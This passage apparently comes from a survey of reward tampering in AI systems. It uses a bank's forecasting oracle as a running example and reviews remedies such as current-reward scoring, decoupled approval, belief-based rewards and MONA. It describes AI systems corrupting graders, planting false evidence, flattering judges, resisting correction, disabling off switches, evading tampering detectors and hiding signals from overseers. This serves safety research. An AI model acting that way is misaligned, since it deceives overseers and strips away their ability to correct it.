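| Ordinary reward maximizer | 8 | 9 | 0.8 plus nine grades from the new grader | 7.9 |
| Change-considering | 8 | At most 7.2 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Change-ignoring | 8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The ordinary maximizer resists the correction if the new grader would give its later answers an average score below about 0.79, and favors the correction if the average would be higher.

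Everitt and colleagues' grid gives the same results when the initial rule wrongly rewards rocks. The change-considering agent avoids the user, who would correct the rule, and keeps gathering rocks. The change-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the rule and the agent gathers diamonds. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues also mentions that a realistic agent that is still learning what to value may modify itself to stop learning, to protect its present values. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected score.

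But the change-ignoring system has no reason to avoid corrupting its grader. If the text that corrupts the grader happened to score 0.81 instead of 0, the system would expect 8.01 points and give that answer, corrupting the grader as a side effect. The change-considering system would not give it, because it would foresee nine bad answers.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Designers can protect the function in other ways, such as backups and access controls, but they have few other ways to make a capable system accept correction. A change-ignoring oracle therefore seems the better choice for anyone who expects the first reward function to be flawed.

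Both designs also help with Wei Dai's worry that an oracle might shape its answers to please whoever later takes over its reward signal. An oracle that uses its current reward function ignores any scores this future controller might give. This protection ends when the takeover happens, because the controller's reward function is then the current one.

### Two claims and three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues state the benefits as two claims, which depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

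- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the system's own actions.
- It is uninformative, meaning that knowing the function doesn't help anyone predict what will happen next.
- It is state-based, meaning that today's function judges the future state of the world and takes no account of what the reward function will be by then.

The paper's Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a change-considering system can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" here allows the function to change, as long as whatever is best under the new version was also best under the old one.

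Claim 3 is that a change-ignoring system has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. This claim needs only the private and state-based assumptions.

Each assumption can fail for the bank's oracle. Suppose the bank publishes its grading rules, and lenders take a looser rule as a sign that the bank has stopped worrying about the freight company. They extend the company's credit, and it survives. An oracle that forecast survival can then raise its score, as measured by today's rule, by getting the rule loosened. Both claims fail because the function is no longer private.

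The oracle can learn from changes to the reward function if the bank's staff rewrite the rubric whenever they learn something. For example, it would learn of a pending lawsuit from a new criterion about it. A change-considering oracle might therefore give a poor first answer to provoke a rewrite, then use what it learns in its next nine answers. A change-ignoring oracle has no such incentive, because it plans as if it will never see the later rubrics.

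The state-based assumption fails if today's rubric gives a mark to any answer that complies with "the grading guide in force on the day of grading". The score then depends on a guide that can change before grading, so an oracle can gain by getting somebody to simplify it.

Designers can usually satisfy the last assumption by writing rubrics that don't refer to later versions. Keeping the function uninformative is harder, since people tend to correct a grader because they have learned something. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't fully hold and recommend judging each case separately.

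### When the scorer is a person

A formula or a grading program is easy to copy, but a person isn't. If the bank's judge is an experienced credit analyst, the oracle can't consult a copy of today's analyst about an outcome in January.

In practice, developers have to replace the judge with a frozen grader, such as a model trained to imitate the analyst's past grades and then no longer updated. This prevents some harm, as the frozen judge did in the self-grading experiment by Zhu and colleagues. But a frozen grader keeps its blind spots, so the answering system exploits those instead of tampering with the grader, which is the kind of gaming that Wang's fixed judges rewarded.

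Persuasive answers would raise the grades given by even a perfect copy of the analyst, because the copy reproduces any effect an answer has on the analyst's grade while the analyst reads it. If flattery adds 0.1 to the analyst's grade, it also adds 0.1 to the copy's. Scoring answers with the copy removes only the gain from lasting effects on the analyst, such as when the first answer persuades the analyst to trust the other nine.

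### False evidence and faulty graders

Scoring answers by the current reward function doesn't stop the oracle from planting a false notice on the news site. The false notice changes the formula's input but not the formula, so January's formula and December's would give the same reward to a forecast that matches the forged record.

The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues has the same limit. Under its theorem, a realistic chess agent leaves its utility function alone, but it could still reprogram the chessboard to report a win. To remove this incentive, the function would have to score what really happened, and a program can learn that only through evidence. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues therefore treated false inputs as a separate problem. One of their proposals for solving it is to base rewards on the system's beliefs about the world.

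The remedy also doesn't improve a grader that was wrong from the start. In the ten-question example, the change-considering system defends the faulty grader and writes padded answers to the end. The change-ignoring system accepts the correction but does nothing to prepare for it. Suppose the bank pays for ten database searches per episode, and the faulty grader gives extra marks for citing many sources in the first answer. The change-ignoring system may use all ten searches on that answer, even if the designer has announced that a better grader is coming. Everitt and colleagues note that systems may be more careful if they allow for several possible future reward functions.

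### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

A system that plans can apply the formula directly. Most language models instead get their behavior from training, so we need to know which training methods produce systems that ignore changes to the reward function.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a related problem, in which the action carried out differs from the one the system chose, for example because a supervisor interrupts a robot. Some algorithms learn to avoid the supervisor, while others behave as if there were none.

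Q-learning is of the second type. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows if the system takes action a in situation s. After each step, it moves this estimate toward

R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next situation s′. The formula assumes that the system will take the best next action, even if a supervisor always prevents it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates approach those for a world without a supervisor, provided that the system keeps trying every action in every situation.

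Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. When a supervisor intervenes, Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the system's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and move toward those that bring more total reward, regardless of how they get it.

One experiment let each algorithm choose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. The reward function had a flaw that the algorithm could exploit in both. Honest work earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the algorithm chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw, in which case the algorithm lost 3 points. Two further tests measured whether an algorithm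 would disable its off switch, and whether it would drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made its later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Chooses | Behavior in simulation | Behavior in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes | No |
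| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 runs. Evolution strategies earned the most, by working honestly only in simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa got caught every time and earned little, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

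The last two columns show the same trade-off as the ten-question example. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to protect themselves from damage.

The important difference between the algorithms is which next action they use when updating their estimates. Earlier researchers had suspected that it was whether an algorithm is on-policy, and learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, and can learn about another. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

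These results, however, cover changes to a system's actions, not changes to its grader. Q-learning ignores a supervisor's interruptions but still learns from the rewards it receives. In the ten-question example, giving the tampering answer earns a Q-learning system 1 for every later question. If it tries that answer often enough, it will value tampering at 9 and honesty at 8, without discounting. To prevent this, developers would also have to calculate the rewards with a function that the tampering can't change.

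### Using the rule in training

Developers of language models could approximate the remedy by saving a copy of the grader before each episode and using it to grade all ten answers. An episode with the tampering answer would then total at most 7.2 points. However, this could teach a model to resist correction. Suppose a designer tries to correct the grader after the first question. The saved copy gives the episode 2.6 points if the model adapts to the correction and 7.9 if it prevents the correction, so training reinforces the resistance.

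To train a change-ignoring model, developers would have to give the corrected episode the 7.2 points that nine more answers would have earned under the old grader. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that the change-ignoring objective is hypothetical and may constrain training. A simpler solution is to correct graders only between episodes, so that no episode contains a correction for the model to resist.

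The scoring formula may also matter less for behavior that a model never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether training with rewards for outcomes makes language models more willing to abandon a familiar action that has stopped working. When the original training text made such switches rare, training with rewards made them rarer still. This result supports Turner's point that reward can't reinforce an action the system never takes, although the experiment wasn't about tampering.

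### Tests on learning systems

Everitt and colleagues tested scoring by the current reward function in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where words on the board state the reward rule. The agent can change the rule by pushing the words. There are more rocks than diamonds, so an ordinary agent learned to change the rule and collect rocks. The agent that used the current rule collected diamonds. It received less reward than the ordinary agent but did the intended task much better.

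This agent had learned separate estimates for collecting rocks and collecting diamonds, and the current rule determined which it used. That works when the rule can reward only two things, but a judge of bankruptcy forecasts may respond to a great many features of an answer. The agent could also push a word by accident and would then go for rocks, as we would expect from a change-ignoring system. Everitt and colleagues thought most algorithms with a model of the world would be fairly easy to convert, and those without one might be harder.

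Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea to two standard learning algorithms that don't need a model of the world. The system learns from a store of past experiences, each of which records a situation, an action, the reward, and what happened next. Their method decides which new experiences may enter the store:

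1. The system compares the reward it received with the reward it expected. If they are close, it keeps the experience.
2. If they differ, it makes two temporary copies of itself. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it.
3. It predicts how both copies would behave and scores them by its present estimate of reward.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

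In the ten-question example, the system might have tampered once and received a run of perfect grades. A copy trained on this experience would tamper more often. That copy's answers would be worth at most 7.2 by the present estimate, compared with 8 for the other copy, so the system would discard the experience.

The researchers tested the method on four grids and three simulated robots, with ten runs for each. They added false sources of reward to the robot tasks, such as a hidden button that gave a robot arm 50 extra points. The ordinary algorithms exploited the false rewards, but systems trained with the new method performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

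The experiments also show the remedy's limits. Opryshko and colleagues found that using a frozen reward model without checking new experiences was enough in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the reward model contained errors. In one run, a simulated four-legged robot raised its predicted reward far above what it could actually earn, while its true performance collapsed.

In one task, an agent waters tomatoes on a grid with a bucket that makes everything look like a watered tomato. The method worked despite this false evidence only when the researchers gave the system a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The bank can't do the same for the freight company, because it lacks a reliable source beyond the oracle's influence.

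The method also needs initial training on experiences free of reward hacking. Without it, the method did no better than the ordinary algorithm. In one grid, 300 steps of this training were enough in every run. But if the initial estimate already assigns high value to the wrong thing, the check won't reject behavior that pursues it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track.

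If the estimate of total reward is never off by more than ε, the method provably rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. This is useful only if ε is small, which the method can't guarantee.

The change-considering system could resist a developer's later attempt to correct the rewards. The new rewards would differ from the system's predictions and trigger the check. The system would then use its old estimate to reject the corrected experiences whenever learning from them led to behavior that this estimate scored lower. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences, so the developer would probably have to correct the estimate together with the rewards.

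## Feedback and evidence that the answers cannot influence

Scoring by the current reward function works best when the scorer rarely changes. But the bank's judge may be new and still working out what makes a good page of reasons. A change-considering oracle has a motive to resist the judge's new standards, and a change-ignoring oracle does nothing to prepare for them. Both can still gain by planting a false notice. Other remedies try to address these problems by basing the score on feedback or evidence that doesn't depend on the oracle's answers.

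### Graders that are still learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. Its main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles which career the child will value. Success is worth 10 points to a child who values banking and 1 point to a child who values medicine, because banking rewards come more easily.

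If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. Formally, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

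where R is a reward function, h is everything the system has done and observed, and the sum covers every possible world μ. The system's actions can change P(μ | h), its knowledge of which world it is in. They can't change P(R | μ), the reward function that belongs to each world.

A weaker condition, called unriggability, requires only that the system can't change the reward function it learns *on average*, but this isn't quite enough. In one example, a coin toss determines whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50 percent either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

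Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point, whichever career the child ends up valuing. A child who knows what each parent would say still asks the mother, because it then scores 9, but would score 1 after asking the father.

A system may also avoid learning from feedback. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid containing a mother, a father, and two objects that stood for careers, a pile of money and a stethoscope. They took the mother's answer about which career to pursue as the correct standard. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". An ordinary learning agent avoided asking them, because until it asked, it gave each career half the weight. It took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, but by the correct standard it had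 earned −0.1.

The bank's new judge could face a similar choice between a lenient standard that rewards fluent pages and a strict one that rewards checked sources. Suppose the oracle's pages would score an average of 0.9 under the lenient standard and 0.6 under the strict one. If its first page can persuade the judge to take advice from a lenient colleague, the oracle gains 0.3 on average for every later question in the episode. It could also avoid mentioning sources so that the judge never thinks about them.

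### Learning what the bank intends

Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to make such learning uninfluenceable. In the first, direct learning, the system tries to maximize the reward function the designers *intend*. It has no direct access to this function and uses people's feedback only as evidence about it.

Suppose the oracle thinks it equally likely that the bank intends the lenient or the strict standard, and submits a fluent page without sources. It believes that the judge would give this page a high grade 90 percent of the time if the bank wants leniency and 30 percent of the time if it wants strictness. By Bayes' rule, a high grade raises the oracle's probability for leniency to 75 percent, and a low grade reduces it to 12.5 percent. High grades occur 60 percent of the time, so the average afterwards is

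0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50 percent,

which is where it started. The oracle can't expect to push its own estimate toward the easier standard.

Now suppose the oracle adds flattery that makes a high grade 95 percent likely under both standards. The grade then provides no evidence about what the bank wants, so the estimate stays at 50 percent. The oracle gains nothing from the flattery and loses information it could have used.

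Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This result depends on the three assumptions behind current-reward-function scoring, adapted to apply to the feedback instead of the reward function.

The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the 90 and 30 percent figures. The system never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how feedback relates to that reward. One existing proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally toward their goals, but feedback that the system has corrupted may not fit that assumption. If the designer forgot to account for flattery, the oracle would treat a flattered judge's high grade as real evidence and move to 75 percent. It wouldn't flatter on purpose, because in its model flattery has no effect, but it would still learn the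 wrong standard.

An oracle can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real correction because it wrongly believes the judge is grading carelessly. This is probably the most serious drawback for a developer who wants to remain able to correct the system.

A direct learner may also seek information too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues worry that a system might forcefully interrogate its user about their preferences. The bank's oracle might fill its page with questions to the judge, or submit an odd page to see how the judge reacts. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule out these methods, because it only stops a system from choosing what it will learn.

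### What the judge would have decided anyway

The second method uses the reward function that would have resulted if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. But if they specify the reward that the envelope would have contained had they never switched the agent on, it again can't influence its goal. The agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

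For the bank, the safe policy might be for the oracle to give only numbers while the judge practices on pages written by human analysts. The oracle would predict what standards the judge would form under that policy, and write its real pages to meet them. The lenient colleague would not affect those standards, because under that policy the judge would not have read the page recommending that colleague. The counterfactual oracle uses the same idea to protect a forecast.

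In the grid, the safe policy was to walk straight to the mother. In one version, each parent independently gave either answer with equal probability. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was 5.2 points, but it earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

This method doesn't need a designer to specify how feedback relates to intentions. The system can learn from experience how judges form their standards, provided the process works the same way in real and imagined cases. But because the method rules out good influence on the judge along with bad, the system may also ignore real corrections. For example, if the oracle teaches the judge a sensible rule that the judge wouldn't have thought of under the safe policy, the oracle then ignores that rule. Both methods can also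 need a lot of computation.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system plans for what the learning process might teach it but ignores the possibility that people will change the process itself. The system then has no motive to prevent such a change, and if the learning goes wrong, the bank can replace the process with one that always returns the current grader.

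### Grading one answer and releasing another

Language models usually learn from grades on their own answers, without an explicit estimate of what their designers want. Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy for this kind of training, called decoupled approval. An oracle would use it like this:

1. It draws two answers to the same question, independently and with the same probabilities.
2. The bank receives the first answer and acts on it.
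3. The judge reads the second answer and grades it according to how good its overall consequences would be.
4. Training uses this grade to make the *second* answer more or less likely in future.

Suppose a fair judge would give 0.8 to an honest answer and 0 to a tampering one. If the bank receives the tampering answer, it leads a technician to install a bug that adds 1 to the next recorded grade, whatever the judge is grading. The recorded grades are then:

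| Answer the bank receives | Grade for an honest answer | Grade for a tampering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tampering | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In ordinary training, the bank receives the same answer that the judge grades, so a tampering answer scores 1.0 and an honest one scores 0.8. When the bank and the judge receive independently drawn answers, the honest answer scores 0.8 more than the tampering one in both rows. The bug raises both grades equally, so it gives neither answer an advantage.

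The general proof uses the REINFORCE update described earlier. Let k be the graded answer, δ(k) its fair grade, and c the corruption caused by the released answer. The update is

(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k).

Because the two answers are independent, the average contribution of c is E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 however the settings change. So, on average, training proceeds as if nobody had corrupted the grades.

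### Tests in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that represents feedback with physical objects. Two blocks lie on the floor, and the distance between them is the score that the agent receives. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also push or throw the blocks. These are the results for one task, averaged over two training runs:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
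|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the agent's own action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on scores the agent couldn't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval led to as little tampering as training on secure scores, where the tampering rate was 6 percent and tampering gained the agent nothing. But most of the improvement came from a simpler change in both approval methods, which gave the agent credit only for the approval of its current action and not for later rewards. These agents had no incentive to create opportunities for tampering, though the one without decoupling still moved a block if it came across one on the way to the apples. In a second pair of runs with Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

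Penalizing an agent when a detector flags tampering can teach it to evade the detector. When the researchers tried the tampering detector on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes.

The approval in the experiment was nearly ideal because it came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A human judge would instead have to imagine the consequences of an answer that nobody will act on.

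The proof also assumes that tampering changes all grades by the same amount. But some tampering raises only the grades of tampering answers, such as a bug that adds 1 point to them. A graded tampering answer then benefits only if the bank has also received one, so its average grade equals the probability of tampering. This exceeds the honest grade of 0.8 only if the oracle already tampers more than 80 percent of the time. If the bug adds 10 points instead, the threshold falls to 8 percent. Decoupling thus suppresses this kind of tampering when it is rare, but can reinforce it when it is already common.

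False evidence also violates the assumption. If the bank scored the second forecast against the January record, a false notice of "no filing" would improve the scores of low forecasts and worsen those of high ones.

Decoupling removes any gain from a released answer's effect on the scorer. Its most important limit for a question-answering system is that the judge still has to read the graded answer. If flattery or an invented court filing in that answer sways the judge, the answer's grade rises, whichever answer the bank received.

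### Rewards for what the system believes

To stop false evidence from paying, Everitt and colleagues consider two ways to give the reward function better information.

A history-based reward function takes as input everything the system has done and observed. In the grid where an agent can tape fake diamonds to its own view, the function could give reward only if the agent took one step up, then one to the right, and stopped, so fetching fake diamonds would earn no reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. However, anyone who can write down the right sequence of moves could just program the agent to make those moves.

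A looser version is more practical. The bank could cancel the score if the oracle's log shows that it sent anything to the news site. This works only if the log covers every route to the site and the reward function can identify bad entries. It also gives no protection if the oracle replaces the reward function, because the old function can no longer penalize it.

The other method, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases rewards on the system's beliefs about the world. A system that predicts future events usually keeps a summary of what it has learned, called a belief state. The reward function takes this summary as its input instead of the raw observations.

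Suppose the oracle forecasts a 0 percent chance of a filing and plants a notice that the company survived. Scored against the record, the forecast gets the highest possible score. But the oracle knows that the notice is false, so if it has learned nothing else about the company, it still believes there is a 30 percent chance that the company filed. Scored against this belief, the forecast of 0 percent gets −0.30, while an honest forecast of 30 percent would have got −0.21. The false notice therefore no longer improves the oracle's score. Actually bankrupting the company still could, because the oracle would then correctly believe that the company had filed.

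The system might instead tamper with its own beliefs, or with the model that produces them. Everitt and colleagues treat this the same way as changes to the reward function. A change-ignoring system plans as if it will keep its current model of the world, so it has no incentive to alter the model.

In practice, the belief state still has to contain the relevant fact, and the reward function has to interpret that state correctly. A model trained only to predict future observations doesn't have to represent the company's true fate if no later observation could reveal it. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in survival as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old reading would reward the opposite of what the bank wants. A system could also score highly by entering belief states that the function misreads.

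### Reading beliefs from inside a model

In a language model, the belief state is a large collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers call the problem of extracting what a model knows "eliciting latent knowledge". ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault and a model that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. The model predicts the same pictures whether it expects the diamond to stay there or expects somebody to tamper with the cameras, and the aim is to tell which of the two it expects.

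In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the research group EleutherAI created models that made a similar problem easier to study. The models answered as accurately as they could when a question began with one name, and followed a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with another. Researchers could then try to tell from a model's internal activity which way it was answering.

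*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing methods that detect measurement tampering, which it defines as manipulating several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. Each example in one dataset is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one, and print the word "Diamond". A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other lines of code fake the shine and the printed word.

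The detection method starts from a model that predicts the measurements well. It uses 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements are always right and 20,000 harder ones in which they may not be, with no labels showing which of the harder programs contain tampering. All three measurements report a diamond in half of the harder programs, and in a fifth of those the diamond is gone. The method must score real diamonds higher than fake ones. Training on the simple programs can fail because a model may learn to recognize "all the measurements are positive" instead of "the diamond is there".

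The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. They also wrote the tampering into the examples rather than training a model to tamper. The set-up would suit the bank well, since it has many old cases in which the register, the news site and the creditors' letters were certainly right. But the bank would need a method that still works when an oracle has had a reason to forge all three.

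More recent work doesn't provide such a method. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing approaches struggle when a question takes several steps of reasoning, and tries to improve on them by studying the model's internal mechanisms. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a negative theoretical result. That paper concerns systems that may know far more than their developers or users, and belief-based rewards would be most useful for such systems.

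*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (September 2026) raises a more direct problem for belief-based rewards. It presents a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, but also shows that developers can train a model to evade the method. Rewarding a model based on such readings would create similar pressure towards evasion, because any change that made the readings look better would earn more reward, whether or not the model's beliefs had changed. For now, reading beliefs looks safer as an occasional check on a finished model than as the source of its reward.

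### Approval without credit for later effects

In REALab, most of the reduction in tampering came from giving the agent no credit for what happened later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favors the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

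where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but training never gives an early action credit for the rewards that actually follow it. A plan with several steps can therefore earn reward only if each step looks good to the overseer when the system takes it.

In the ten-question example, an ordinary system gave up 0.8 points on the first answer to get perfect grades on the next nine. Under MONA, those later grades don't count toward the first answer's reward, so tampering earns 0 and answering honestly earns 0.8. The system also has no reason to stop anyone from correcting its later graders. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control any later state or reward. However, it can still gain by manipulating whoever approves the current step.

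The MONA tampering experiment uses a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly twice as much. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

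In another experiment, which comes closer to a system that writes its own answer key, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, its code passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones. The two methods used the same grades and differed only in whether the test-writing step got credit for the reward the code earned.

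In a further experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone, for instance by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Training with MONA didn't, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with approval based on the outcome after a frozen model finished the task. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems good in advance, because approval based on outcomes rewards any step that leads to a good outcome, including hiding nationality in the tone.

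MONA suits forecasting poorly because the January record is an outcome, and an answer that people have read may have influenced it. If the bank followed MONA strictly, it would reward the forecast in December according to how sound the judge thought it was. Training would then not reward the oracle for tampering with the record, but it would reward forecasts for matching the judge's opinion instead of the facts. The bank would do better to keep scoring forecasts against the record and use MONA for the steps an oracle takes before it answers, such as searching the web or running code.

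### The cost of MONA and a follow-up

A MONA system can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognize that the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA system would probably not have found it. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results, or giving a flattering answer. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and that gets harder as systems become more capable.

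In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still notice and fix reward hacking. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get around their grader.

The camera experiment gave the agent almost perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval that a simple model had learned from examples:

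| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. In the last row, the agent never tampered but hardly ever did the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, so this is weak evidence of safety. The runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a tampering one. Still, the experiment shows that MONA's good results depended on a quality of approval that a developer may not be able to supply.

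### Which remedy protects which target

The table compares these remedies with those from earlier sections. Each entry gives the kind of tampering that the remedy prevents or makes unprofitable if its assumptions hold.

| Remedy | Judge | Resolution procedure | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function scoring | Changing the standards for later answers | Changing the formula, but not planting evidence | Overwriting the score |
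| Uninfluenceable learning | Steering standards that are still forming | None | Overwriting grades, if the system models the feedback correctly |
| Decoupled approval | Released answers that shift all grades equally | Doesn't use the record | Adding the same amount to every score |
| Belief-based rewards | False claims that the system itself doesn't believe | Planting evidence, if the belief state is readable | None |
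| MONA | Preparing the judge for later steps | Doesn't use the record | Tampering that pays off only in later steps |
| Counterfactual oracle | Doesn't use a judge | Influence through people who read the answer | None |
| Debate | Some persuasive mistakes | None | None |
| Sealed room and signed grades | None | Doesn't use the record | Reaching or forging the score, while the isolation and the key hold |

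Designers can combine many of these methods. Everitt and colleagues pair belief-based rewards with scoring that uses the current reward function and ignores changes to that function. Under their assumptions, this removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. For a forecast, the counterfactual oracle and signed grades would be easy to combine, since the first deals with readers and the second with the computer that stores the score.

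The judge is harder to protect because most of the entries in that column concern *later* answers or steps. Only debate directly addresses flattery or a misleading selection of true facts in the page being graded, and it raised accuracy only slightly in the mathematics experiments.
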